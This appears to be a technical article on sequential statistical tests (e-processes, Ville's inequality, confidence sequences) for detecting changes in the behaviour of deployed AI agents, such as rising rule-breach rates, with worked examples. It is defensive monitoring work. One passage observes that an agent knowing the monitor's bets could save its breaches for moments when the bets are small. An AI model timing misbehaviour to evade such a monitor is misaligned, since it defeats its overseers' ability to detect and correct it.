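# Sequential tests with guaranteed false-alarm limits for detecting changes in the behaviour of AI agents

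## Why repeated checks of an agent's behaviour raise false alarms

Sequential tests are statistical procedures for data that arrive one observation at a time. After each observation, the test either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. Such tests can monitor AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in steps and act through tools such as a browser, a database or a code interpreter. The test raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed. But even an unchanged agent's behaviour varies a little by chance from hour to hour, and a monitor that checks often enough will eventually raise a false alarm because of a run of unusually poor results. Tests with a guaranteed false-alarm limit keep the probability of that error below a level the operator chooses beforehand, however long the monitoring lasts.

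### The stream and what can change it

Every action of a deployed agent leaves a trace, such as a tool call, a refusal, a rule breach or an answer that a second model can grade. Scoring these traces in order produces a stream, with one observation after each action, answer or run. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes in general how a scoring function reduces each completed interaction, made up of the prompt, the response and any feedback from the user or a tool, to one number. The monitor uses only these numbers, so the choice of score determines which changes it can detect. For example, if an agent breaks rules as often as before but has moved from careless formatting to deleting files, a stream that records only "breach" or "no breach" will not show the change.

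A change in the distribution of behaviour means that the probabilities of the agent's possible actions have moved, so one odd action is not in itself a change. The probabilities can move when the provider replaces the model, the operator edits the prompt or connects a new tool, the agent's memory fills up, or a different group of users arrives with different requests. The operator does not always hear of the change. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour can shift while its public name stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed (cited in Kaplan, 2026, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*).

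Other cases are harder to interpret. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) records a database function that passed every test with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The paper suggests that a silent change in the provider's infrastructure may be the cause. A single failure could also be chance, because a language model does not always give the same answer. Kaplan mentions a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which repeating a question to the same version produced a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A statistical test helps distinguish a real change from this kind of variation.

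A change in behaviour need not be harmful. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, measures drift between two versions as the share of requests on which they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or escalating to a human. A value above zero is a reason to inspect those requests, since the update may have improved the outcomes. Similarly, an alarm from a sequential test is evidence that behaviour has changed, but someone still has to find out what changed.

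### An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of its actions

Suppose an agent breaks a certain rule in 2% of its actions. Its operator accepts this rate but wants to know if it rises, say to 5%. Let $X_t = 1$ if action $t$ breaks the rule and $X_t = 0$ otherwise.

The null hypothesis is the precise statement of normal behaviour that the monitor tests. Here it is that every action has a probability of at most 2% of breaking the rule, whatever happened before it:

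$$H_0:\quad P(X_t = 1 \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) \le 0.02 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The symbol $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ stands for the record of all information available after action $t-1$. The sequence of these growing records is called the filtration. In the simplest case the record contains only the earlier zeros and ones, but it may also include the prompts, the tool outputs or the time of day.

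The words "whatever happened before it" mean that an agent can violate this null hypothesis even if its average breach rate is normal. For example, an agent that averages a 2% breach rate over a month violates it if each breach raises the probability of another on the next action to 20%. This matters for long-running agents because their earlier actions remain in their context and influence later ones.

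A false alarm is an alarm that the monitor raises while the null hypothesis is true. The level alpha, written $\alpha$, is the operator's upper limit on the probability of a false alarm, for example 5%. Once the null hypothesis becomes false, the important measure is the detection delay, the number of observations between the change and the alarm. If the rate rises from action 3,001 onward and the alarm follows action 3,240, the delay is 240 observations. An operator can always reduce false alarms by accepting a longer delay, and the aim is to keep that added delay as short as possible.

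One more term concerns the moment of the alarm. A stopping time is a rule for stopping that uses only the record so far. "Stop at the third breach" is a stopping time. "Stop just before the third breach" is not, since nobody can follow it without seeing the future. Xie writes the alarm of a monitor as

$$\tau = \inf\{t \ge 1 : W_t > b\},$$

the first time at which some running statistic $W_t$, computed from the observations up to $t$, exceeds a threshold $b$. The whole difficulty is to choose $W_t$ and $b$ so that an unchanged agent rarely triggers the rule at any time, and not just at one time that the operator has picked out beforehand.

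### What happens when an ordinary test repeats

An ordinary significance test works well when used as designed, for a single look at a sample of fixed size. For example, an operator might wait for 1,000 actions and then count the breaches. An agent with a breach rate of exactly 2% produces 20 on average, and the probability of 29 or more is 3.3%. Raising the alarm at 29 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability below 5%, whereas a threshold of 28 would give 5.07%. The test also has high power, because an agent with a breach rate of 5% produces 50 on average and almost never fewer than 29. However, the operator learns nothing from the test before action 1,000 or about any action after it.

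If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the operator can apply the same test every evening to that day's count. Each test has a 3.3% chance of a false alarm. *Monitors*, in the documentation of the evaluation software GLIDE, gives the probability of at least one false alarm after $t$ separate tests at level $\alpha$: $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. For this agent, that probability passes one half on day 21 and reaches 95% after 90 days, even if the agent's behaviour never changes.

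The false-alarm rate still grows when each test uses all the data so far, but more slowly than when each day's data are tested separately. In 1969, Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the rates for normally distributed data and equally spaced "looks", each an analysis of all the data collected up to that point. With a 5% test at every look, the false-alarm rate is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53% after 1,000, according to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*. Zhang's lecture notes, *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, add 19.3% for 10 looks and 100% for infinitely many. The rates start lower for yes-or-no data, such as breaches of a rule, because a count moves in whole steps. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints rates for matched pairs, where each pair counts as a preference for one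 treatment or the other.

| Number of 5% tests | New data each time | All data so far, normal distribution | All data so far, yes-or-no outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.2% | not given |
| 10 | 40.1% | 19.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 37.4% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53.0% | not given |

The probability of a false alarm still tends to one when each look reuses the old data, because looks that are far enough apart are almost independent. Neighbouring looks, such as those at actions 1,000 and 1,001, rest on nearly the same observations and nearly always agree, so the second adds very little risk. By action 100,000, however, the first 1,000 actions make up only 1% of the sample, and the correlation between the test statistics at actions 1,000 and 100,000 is 0.1. The look at action 100,000 therefore has almost a new 5% chance of a false alarm, and so does the look at action 10,000,000.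 An endless stream contains infinitely many looks this far apart, so one of them will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Raising the threshold from two standard deviations to five only delays the false alarm.

The numbers in the third column grow slowly, but they can still become large at realistic sample sizes. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, finds severe inflation at 10,000 observations, a sample size it describes as quite common for web applications. Even under a more cautious rule, which also requires the sample to be large enough for the effect observed so far, the paper finds a false-alarm rate more than twice the nominal rate. An agent can produce 10,000 actions in days. Tests that discard old data do worse, as expected from the second column. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) re-ran a rolling test at the 5% level at every new observation, and it raised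 false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

### Older remedies and the missing last look

Medical statisticians met this problem early, because they check trials repeatedly so that they can stop one that shows clear benefit or harm. Their solution was to fix the number of looks in advance and make each test stricter. The crudest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\alpha$ by the number of looks, so with an overall limit of 5%, each of ten looks is tested at 0.5%. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for the overlap in data between looks. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's calculation that ten looks can each be tested at 1.07% while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Later schemes differ in how they distribute the strictness across looks. For five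 looks, Stuart Pocock's scheme uses a threshold of 1.58% every time, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's starts at 0.0005% and ends at 4.13%, which makes it very hard to stop early but leaves the final test almost as lenient as a single test at 5%.

These designs work well for a vaccine trial with five planned analyses, but monitoring an agent has no planned end. After the fifth look the operator has used up all of $\alpha$ and must either switch the monitor off or start a new schedule with a new $\alpha$. Repeatedly starting new schedules amounts to running a series of separate tests again. The alpha-spending method of Gordon Lan and David DeMets (1983) is more flexible because it fixes how much of $\alpha$ the analyst may use by each stage of the study but leaves the number and timing of the looks open. However, it still measures progress against a planned total, and the decision to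 take a look must not depend on the data. An operator who checks the agent because yesterday's numbers seemed odd breaks that condition. Lindon of Netflix, writing in *ERCIM News* in 2026, similarly criticises the use of group-sequential methods for software releases, where measurements arrive in real time but the method requires a small number of analyses set beforehand.

A monitor can run without a planned final check if $\alpha$ is split into infinitely many shares that add up to the whole. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) explores such plans based on geometric series. The false-alarm guarantee holds, but the chance of detecting a change depends on how fast the shares shrink. Suppose the monitor tests after every action and halves the share each time, from 2.5% to 1.25% and so on. If the agent breaks the rule in 5% of its actions, the p-value of the accumulated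 data shrinks by only about 1.6% per action on average, while the threshold shrinks by 50%. After the first few actions, the test has practically no chance of detecting the change. Shares proportional to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of actions so far, shrink more slowly and do allow detection. But the share for action 1,000 is about three in a hundred million, so an alarm at that point requires 49 breaches, compared with 29 for the single planned test. Such an agent would reach 49 by then about half the time.

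Factories took a different approach with the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s. The chart shows a measurement from each batch and raises an alarm when a point lies more than three standard deviations ("three sigma") from the normal mean. In batches of 100 actions, the example agent averages 2 breaches with a standard deviation of 1.4, so 7 breaches trigger an alarm. The probability of a false alarm is 0.4% per batch, which adds up to 33% over 10,000 actions and 98% over 100,000. The average wait for the first false alarm is long, about 25,000 actions, and detection is fairly quick. At a breach rate of 5%, a batch has a 23% chance of triggering an alarm, so the average delay is about 430 actions. That may be good enough for a production line where an inspection costs little. An operator who suspends an agent at every alarm, or who runs hundreds of agents, may want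 to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which no chart with fixed limits can do.

### From Ville and Wald to tests by betting

The mathematics for such a limit is older than most of these remedies. In 1939 Jean Ville proved a theorem that bounds the probability that a gambler's fortune in a fair game ever reaches a given level. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops once the evidence for either is strong enough. The US National Defense Research Committee considered the test useful enough to keep secret, so Wald first described it in a restricted report in September 1943 and published it in 1945. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, it never caught on in clinical trials, possibly because it can run forever when the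 truth lies between the two hypotheses. That matters little for a monitor, which is meant to run forever. Herbert Robbins and his colleagues later built tests and interval estimates whose guarantees hold at all times at once. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that these ideas filled only a small niche until around 2017, when several general methods appeared for null hypotheses that cover many distributions, and interest in testing by betting grew rapidly.

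In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app with no effect, testing the data after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000. Stopping at the first p-value below 5% gave a false positive in 37.6% of the trials, close to the classical figure. An e-process, which tracks the winnings of a bettor who bets against the null hypothesis, gave one in 2.2%. But when they gave the app a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process had detected it in only 21% of the trials by 200 pupils per group, compared with 52% for an ordinary test planned for exactly that sample size. By 1,000 pupils per group, the e-process had detected the effect in 92% of the trials.

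## How a betting score limits false alarms at all times

The e-process that Patra and Jha tried on their reading app is an example of a general method called testing by betting. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis before each action of the agent. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or worse, so nobody can expect to profit from an unchanged agent. If the bettor grows rich anyway, the agent has probably changed, so the monitor raises the alarm when the bettor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 1,000 units for $\alpha = 0.001$.

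### E-values, test supermartingales and e-processes

A single bet is a ticket that costs one unit and pays an amount depending on the next observation. Take again the agent that breaks a rule in at most 2% of its actions, and suppose the operator fears a rise to 6%. A suitable ticket pays 3 units if the next action breaks the rule and 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959 units, if it does not. At a breach rate of exactly 2%, the expected payoff equals the price:

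$$0.02 \times 3 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.94}{0.98} = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1.$$

At a breach rate of 1% the expected payoff is only 0.98, so the bettor loses 2% of the stake on average.

The payoff of this ticket is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most one under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows. Each of the two possible payoffs, 0.06/0.02 and 0.94/0.98, is a likelihood ratio, the probability of an outcome at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the normal rate. Ramdas and colleagues point out that if the null hypothesis consists of a single distribution with density $p$, every e-value $E$ with expected value one is a likelihood ratio, because $E \times p$ is a density. Choosing a bet therefore amounts to choosing which change to detect.

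The bettor puts the whole payoff of each ticket into the next one, so the payoffs multiply. After $t$ actions with $k$ breaches, the wealth is

$$M_t = 3^k \left(\frac{0.94}{0.98}\right)^{t-k}.$$

This process starts at one, never becomes negative, and satisfies

$$E[M_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] \le M_{t-1}$$

under the null hypothesis: whatever has happened so far, the bettor does not expect the next action to bring a gain. A process with these three properties is a test supermartingale. If the expected change is exactly zero, as it is at a breach rate of exactly 2%, it is also a test martingale.

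An e-process is slightly more general. The textbook by Ramdas and Wang (2025), *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, defines it as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most one at every stopping time, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. Test supermartingales qualify, but for some very broad null hypotheses no single bet has any prospect of gain. The bettor can then play a separate game against each distribution in the null hypothesis and count only the smallest of the resulting fortunes. One e-process of this kind is

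$$E_t = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^t \hat q_{i-1}(X_i)}{\max_{p}\ \prod_{i=1}^t p(X_i)},$$

where $\hat q_{i-1}$ is a forecast based on the observations before $X_i$, and the maximum runs over all distributions in the null hypothesis. The true distribution cannot fit the data better than the best-fitting one. So if the null hypothesis is true, $E_t$ never exceeds the wealth of a bettor who plays against the true distribution alone, and that wealth is a test martingale.

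### Ville's inequality and its proof

Ville's inequality states that if $M_t$ is an e-process, then under the null hypothesis

$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\tau$ be the first time at which the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and let the bettor stop at $\tau$ or at action $n$, whichever comes first. This is a stopping time, so the expected wealth at that moment is at most one. In every run that reaches the threshold by action $n$, the wealth on stopping is at least $1/\alpha$, and in all other runs it is at least zero. Hence

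$$1 \ \ge\ E[M_{\min(\tau,n)}] \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, P(\tau \le n),$$

and so $P(\tau \le n) \le \alpha$. The second step is Markov's inequality, which says that a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most one can't reach $1/\alpha$ more often than a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. The bound does not depend on $n$, so it still holds as $n$ grows without limit.

The guarantee holds however often the operator looks, and for whatever reason. An alarm also remains valid if the wealth later falls, because the inequality covers the highest value the wealth ever reaches. An ordinary p-value, by contrast, depends on when the analyst would have stopped. Ramdas and Wang give the example of an analyst, Bob, who plans 10,000 observations and reports a p-value of 0.04 at the end. When his manager asks what he would have done if the halfway figures had been extreme, he admits that he would have stopped.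 This makes the p-value incorrect, even though he did not in fact stop. The value of an e-process after 10,000 observations remains valid whatever Bob would have done.

The operator may also change bets during the test. Suppose the wealth stands at 8 when the operator reads the log and decides to look for a different kind of change. The operator can continue from 8 with new bets, and the wealth then needs to grow by a factor of 125 to reach 1,000. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined process is still an e-process, even if the operator switched because of the data and had not planned the new bets beforehand.

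### Why the bet must come before the observation

*Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021) describes a bettor who chooses a payoff function in each round before seeing the outcome. The bettor may base this choice on anything in the record $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$, including earlier breaches, prompts and the bettor's own losses. The expected payoff given that record is still at most one, and the proof requires no other condition.

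The guarantee fails if the bettor can see the outcome before betting. A bettor who buys the ticket only when the action turns out to be a breach triples their wealth at every breach and never loses any. At the normal breach rate of 2%, this wealth grows by an expected 4% per action and passes 1,000 at the seventh breach, after about 350 actions on average. An operator can easily make the same mistake without noticing, by fitting the size of a bet to data that include the current observation or by deciding what counts as a breach after reading the agent's output.

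The agent, however, can know the bets without weakening the false-alarm limit. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, consider an adversary who sees each bet before choosing the distribution of the next observation. As long as that distribution has the mean specified under the null hypothesis, the probability of a false alarm stays below $\alpha$. Knowing the bets could still help an agent avoid detection, because it could save its breaches for moments when the bets are small.

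### From 2% to 6%, and the general rule for the delay

Once the agent's breach rate has risen to 6%, the bets favour the bettor. The logarithm of the wealth goes up by $\log 3 = 1.099$ at a breach and down by 0.0417 at any other action, so on average it changes by

$$0.06 \log 3 + 0.94 \log\frac{0.94}{0.98} \approx 0.0267$$

per action. The wealth doubles about every 26 actions. To reach 1,000, its logarithm must climb to 6.91, which takes about $6.91/0.0267 \approx 258$ actions. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the threshold is 20, its logarithm is 3.00, and detection takes about 112 actions. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller always costs the same 86 actions here, because the delay depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

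These figures are about 15 actions too low because the wealth can cross the threshold only at a breach and usually jumps past it. The delay also varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of roughly 160 actions for the threshold of 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the bettor has one unit when the change happens, but the bettor has lost much of that money after a long normal period.

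The same reasoning gives a general rule. If observations come from a distribution $Q$ after the change and the null hypothesis is a single distribution $P$, the average growth of the log wealth under likelihood-ratio bets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

a measure of how easily one can tell data from $Q$ apart from data from $P$. The expected delay is therefore about

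$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}.$$

Ramdas and Wang prove that for independent observations no e-process has a higher long-run growth rate than this one, even one designed with exact knowledge of how the agent behaves after the change.

When a breach rate moves from $p$ to $p+\delta$, the divergence and its first derivative are both zero at $\delta = 0$, and its second derivative there is $1/(p(1-p))$. For small shifts the divergence is therefore close to $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$. Halving the shift divides this by four, which makes the delay about four times as long. The table is for a bettor who knows the new rate. It starts with a shift of four percentage points and halves the shift in each later row.

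| Breach rate after the change | Growth of log wealth per action | Actions to reach 20 ($\alpha = 0.05$) | Actions to reach 1,000 ($\alpha = 0.001$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0267 | 112 | 258 |
| 4% | 0.0079 | 378 | 871 |
| 3% | 0.0022 | 1,352 | 3,118 |
| 2.5% | 0.0006 | 5,066 | 11,681 |

The delay grows by a factor of 3.4 in the first step and 3.7 in the last, and this factor approaches four as the shift gets smaller. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the test would detect a rise to 6% within hours, but a rise to 2.5% only after more than a week.

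At action 1,000, continuous monitoring needs more breaches to raise an alarm than a single planned test does. The single test at the 5% level needed 29, and the plan that spread $\alpha$ over all actions in proportion to $1/t^2$ needed 49. The betting score needs 40 breaches to reach 20.

### Bets when the new rate is unknown

The operator rarely knows the new breach rate. The ticket designed for 6% increases the bettor's wealth over time only if the breach rate exceeds about 3.7%. If the rate rises from 2% to 3%, the null hypothesis is false, but the bettor's wealth shrinks by about 0.7% per action on average and will probably never reach the threshold.

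To see what can be varied, write the ticket in another form. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas study scores $X_t$ between 0 and 1, which may be breach indicators or grades, and bets that multiply the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda_t (X_t - m),$$

where $m$ is the normal mean and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. With $m = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 2.04$ this is exactly the ticket above. A positive $\lambda$ bets that the mean is higher than $m$, and a negative one that it is lower. To keep the wealth from becoming negative, $\lambda$ must lie between $-1/(1-m)$ and $1/m$, here between $-1.02$ and 50. If the null hypothesis says that the mean is at most $m$, only bets with $\lambda \ge 0$ are allowed. The bets need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The authors also prove that when the null hypothesis states only that the mean is $m$ at every step, whatever came before, every test martingale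 has this form.

The Kelly criterion gives the best size. John Kelly proposed it in 1956 for gamblers who reinvest their winnings: choose the $\lambda$ that maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth. For a breach rate $q$ this gives

$$\lambda^* = \frac{q-m}{m(1-m)}.$$

Choosing the bet that maximises expected wealth would probably ruin the bettor. At a breach rate of 6%, that is the largest bet, $\lambda = 50$, which triples the expected wealth at every action. But it multiplies the wealth by 50 at a breach and reduces it to zero otherwise, so the bettor has a 94% chance of having nothing left to bet after the first action.

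Moderate errors in the size of the bet are less serious, though it is better to bet too little than too much. If the true rate is 6% and the bettor prepares for 4%, the expected delay at the threshold of 1,000 rises from 258 to about 311 actions. Preparing for 10% raises it to about 418.

The bettor can avoid guessing by splitting the starting unit of money equally between, say, ten accounts, each with a different $\lambda$. The total is still a test supermartingale, because an average of bets with no expected profit also has none. Accounts with poor bets shrink, and the best account soon holds most of the money. The total is always at least a tenth of what the best bet would have made from the full unit, so it reaches 1,000 no later than that bet alone would have reached 10,000. The expected delay is at most about a third longer than with the best of the ten bets. Statisticians call this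 the method of mixtures. A mixture can also spread the money over a continuous range of $\lambda$, or divide it between bets on a rise and bets on a fall. With half the money on each side, a rise to 6% takes about 26 more actions to detect than with all the money on a rise.

The other approach is the plug-in bet, which estimates the best $\lambda$ from the past. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas choose the constant bet that would have earned the most on all earlier observations and place it on the next one. For yes-or-no data this means putting the breach rate observed so far into Kelly's formula. With other scores the calculation requires a numerical search at every step, so they also offer an approximation,

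$$\lambda_t = \frac{\hat\mu_{t-1} - m}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1} + (\hat\mu_{t-1} - m)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu_{t-1}$ and $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ are the estimated mean and variance of the earlier scores. The approximation assumes that $\lambda(X_t - m)$ is small, which does not hold for rare breaches. Even with the correct mean and variance for a 6% rate, it gives $\lambda = 0.69$ instead of 2.04, and the delay at the threshold of 1,000 rises from 258 to about 385 actions. For breach indicators, Kelly's formula is both simpler and better.

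Plug-in bets perform worst early on. If the very first action is a breach, the observed rate is 100%, the formula gives $\lambda = 50$, and the bettor loses all the money on the next normal action. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore cap the bet at a half or three quarters of the permitted maximum. At half the maximum, a normal action still halves the bettor's wealth. An operator who expects breaches to remain rare can set a much lower cap, since any cap fixed beforehand preserves the guarantee.

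As data accumulate, the estimate converges and the loss per action shrinks to zero. Ramdas and Wang show that, for independent observations, a plug-in bettor eventually achieves the same growth rate as the best constant bet. Shekhar and Ramdas measure the loss by regret, the gap between the bettor's log wealth and that of the best fixed strategy, and use it to derive the power and expected sample size of their tests. Larger regret delays the alarm longer but never makes a false alarm more likely.

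### Confidence sequences for steady and drifting rates

After an alarm indicates that the breach rate is no longer normal, the operator will want to know the current rate, which the same betting method can estimate. For every candidate rate $m$ between 0 and 1, a separate bettor bets against the hypothesis that $m$ is the true rate. At any time, the confidence set contains all candidates whose bettor's score has not yet reached $1/\alpha$. The true rate drops out only if the score of the bettor betting against it reaches $1/\alpha$, and by Ville's inequality the probability of that ever happening is at most $\alpha$. The sets therefore form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least $1-\alpha$ they all contain the true rate. The operator can check the current set after any action and can treat the exclusion of all rates up to 2% as an alarm.

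Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that the mean is the same at every step given the past. An agent's breach rate may drift, so let $\mu_i$ be the probability that action $i$ is a breach, given everything before it. A confidence sequence can still cover the running average $\bar\mu_t = (\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_t)/t$. This uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved for bounded observations, by which

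$$\exp\!\left(\lambda (X_i - \mu_i) - \lambda^2/8\right)$$

is an e-value for every $\lambda$, whatever $\mu_i$ is. When these e-values multiply, their exponents add up, so the product depends on the unknown rates only through their sum. Ville's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and for all $t$ at once,

$$\bar\mu_t \ >\ \bar X_t - \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\lambda t} - \frac{\lambda}{8},$$

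where $\bar X_t$ is the observed breach rate. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.16$, the bound after 1,000 actions lies 3.9 percentage points below the observed rate. An agent that breaks the rule in 6% of its actions would push the bound above 2% after about 940 actions.

That is slow, mainly because the term $\lambda^2/8$ allows for the largest possible variance, 0.25, while breaches at a rate of 6% have a variance of only 0.056. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also use a process that replaces this term with

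$$\left(-\log(1-\lambda) - \lambda\right)(X_i - \hat\mu_{i-1})^2$$

for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the penalty depends on how far the scores actually fall from their estimated mean. It remains valid with a separate $\mu_i$ for every action, and with $\lambda = 0.41$ it shortens the wait to about 310 actions. The ticket for 6% needed 112, but its alarm supports a weaker conclusion. It is evidence that at least some actions had a breach probability above 2%, but the average may still be normal. When the lower bound on $\bar\mu_t$ passes 2%, the average itself has been too high.

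A fixed $\lambda$ has the drawback that the bound never comes closer to the observed rate than $\lambda/8$, or two percentage points in the first example. If $\lambda$ shrinks over time instead, the bound applies to a weighted average that gives early actions more influence. A mixture over $\lambda$ with a normal distribution avoids both problems and yields

$$|\bar X_t - \bar\mu_t| < \frac{1}{t}\sqrt{\left(\frac t4 + \rho\right)\log\frac{t/4+\rho}{\alpha^2 \rho}},$$

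where the operator sets the positive number $\rho$ in advance. With $\rho = 315$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is 1.5 percentage points after 10,000 actions and 0.5 after 100,000. A running average is still slow to reflect a recent change. If 9,000 actions at 2% precede 1,000 actions at 6%, the average is only 2.4%, well within the margin.

### How much of alpha the threshold leaves unused

Ville's inequality is an upper bound, and the real probability of a false alarm is usually lower. De la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculate by how much. Let $T_b$ be the first time that a test supermartingale reaches a threshold $b$. For any horizon of $N$ observations,

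$$1 = b\,P(T_b \le N) + V + D + R.$$

The identity accounts for the bettor's one unit of starting money. $V$ is the expected overshoot, the amount by which the wealth jumps past the threshold. $D$ is the expected total loss from unfavourable odds before any crossing. $R$ is the money that remains, on average, in runs that have not crossed by the horizon. The false-alarm probability is exactly $1/b$ if all three are zero, and lower if any of them is positive.

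In the running example, a breach triples the wealth, so a bettor just below 1,000 can overshoot the threshold and land almost anywhere up to 3,000. There is also a loss from unfavourable odds if the agent's normal rate is below 2%. At exactly 2% and with no horizon, the overshoot is the only loss, and the false-alarm probability is about 0.07% instead of the permitted 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to about 700 would raise the probability to the permitted 0.1%, but the alarm would come only about 13 actions sooner.

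De la Peña and colleagues report a similarly modest gain for a test on exponentially distributed waiting times. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 raises the false-alarm probability over unlimited monitoring time from 4% to exactly 5% and shortens the expected delay from 120.9 to 112.5 observations.

The threshold can be lowered further when the test has a fixed horizon, because much of the money may still be in runs that have not crossed it. For a fair coin tested against a 60% chance of heads over 150 tosses, a threshold of 20 gives a false-alarm probability of 2.95% and detects the biased coin in 64% of cases. Lowering the threshold to 13.15 raises the false-alarm probability to 4.99% and the detection rate to 71%. When the alternative is a 90% chance of heads and the horizon is 50 tosses, a lower threshold can hardly improve detection, because the threshold of 20 already detects the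 bias in 99.96% of cases.

The lower threshold is valid only up to its horizon. In a test of whether the order of observations matters, de la Peña and colleagues estimated from a million simulated runs that a threshold of 11.2 keeps the false-alarm probability at 5% for 200 observations. If monitoring continued forever, the probability would be between 5% and 8.3%. The upper figure adds $R/b$ to the 5%, because the money $R$ left in the other runs limits the probability of a later crossing to $R/b$. A calculation over a finite horizon can therefore justify a threshold for unlimited monitoring. For the same test, calculating over 200 observations lowered the unlimited threshold from 20 to 18.7, and calculating over 2,000 lowered it to 17.8. These thresholds are estimates, and a strict guarantee would have to allow for simulation error.

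The threshold $1/\alpha$ needs no further check, but an operator who lowers it must also check the new threshold against every distribution in the null hypothesis. With a constant positive bet on breaches, extra breaches can only increase the wealth, so the operator only has to check the worst case, an agent that breaks the rule at a rate of exactly 2% throughout. With plug-in bets, an early breach changes all later bets, so the operator can't rely on checking that case alone.

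### Wald's test can also accept the null hypothesis

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses the same likelihood ratio but adds a second threshold, below one. If $\beta$ is the permitted probability of missing a real difference, the test rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ and accepts it when the ratio falls to $\beta$. These thresholds are slightly stricter than Wald's approximations, $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and $\beta/(1-\alpha)$.

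The second threshold saves a lot of data when the aim is a final decision. Ramdas and Wang simulate a coin that lands heads with probability 50% or 60%, with both error limits at 5%. The best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses. Wald's test stops after an average of 138 tosses if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. If the true probability is 55%, halfway between the hypotheses, it takes 235. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error probabilities as low has a smaller expected sample size under either hypothesis.

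That result concerns two fully specified distributions and one stopping rule. An e-process instead measures the evidence at whatever time someone chooses to look, and e-processes exist for many null hypotheses, such as a bound on a mean, that have no single likelihood ratio to calculate. Shekhar and Ramdas work with tests that stop only to reject the null hypothesis. Such a test can have "power one", meaning that it eventually detects every change it is designed for, whereas a test that can also stop to accept the null will sometimes miss a change.

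Accepting the null hypothesis is harmful in monitoring because it ends the test. If the breach rate rises to 3%, the likelihood ratio for 6% against 2% tends to fall, so Wald's test would usually accept a rate of 2% that is no longer true. With $\beta = 0.05$, the test would also accept the null hypothesis after about 160 actions by an agent that is behaving normally, so it would stop long before a change at action 3,001.

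## Comparing an agent with a reference copy

The tests described so far need a number for normal behaviour, such as a breach rate of 2%. An operator who can still query the approved version of the agent does not need one. The operator sends each prompt to both the approved version and the current one, and the null hypothesis is that the two behave alike. This also protects against false alarms when users' requests change. If the requests get harder, for example, both versions will break the rule more often.

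### Betting on the difference between two versions

Let $X_t = 1$ if the approved version breaks the rule on prompt $t$, and $Y_t = 1$ if the current version does. A bettor who suspects that the current version is worse multiplies the wealth by

$$1 + \lambda (Y_t - X_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

If the current version breaks the rule no more often than the approved one, the expected difference is at most zero and the bettor can't expect a profit. As before, the monitor raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The wealth doesn't change on a prompt where both versions do the same.

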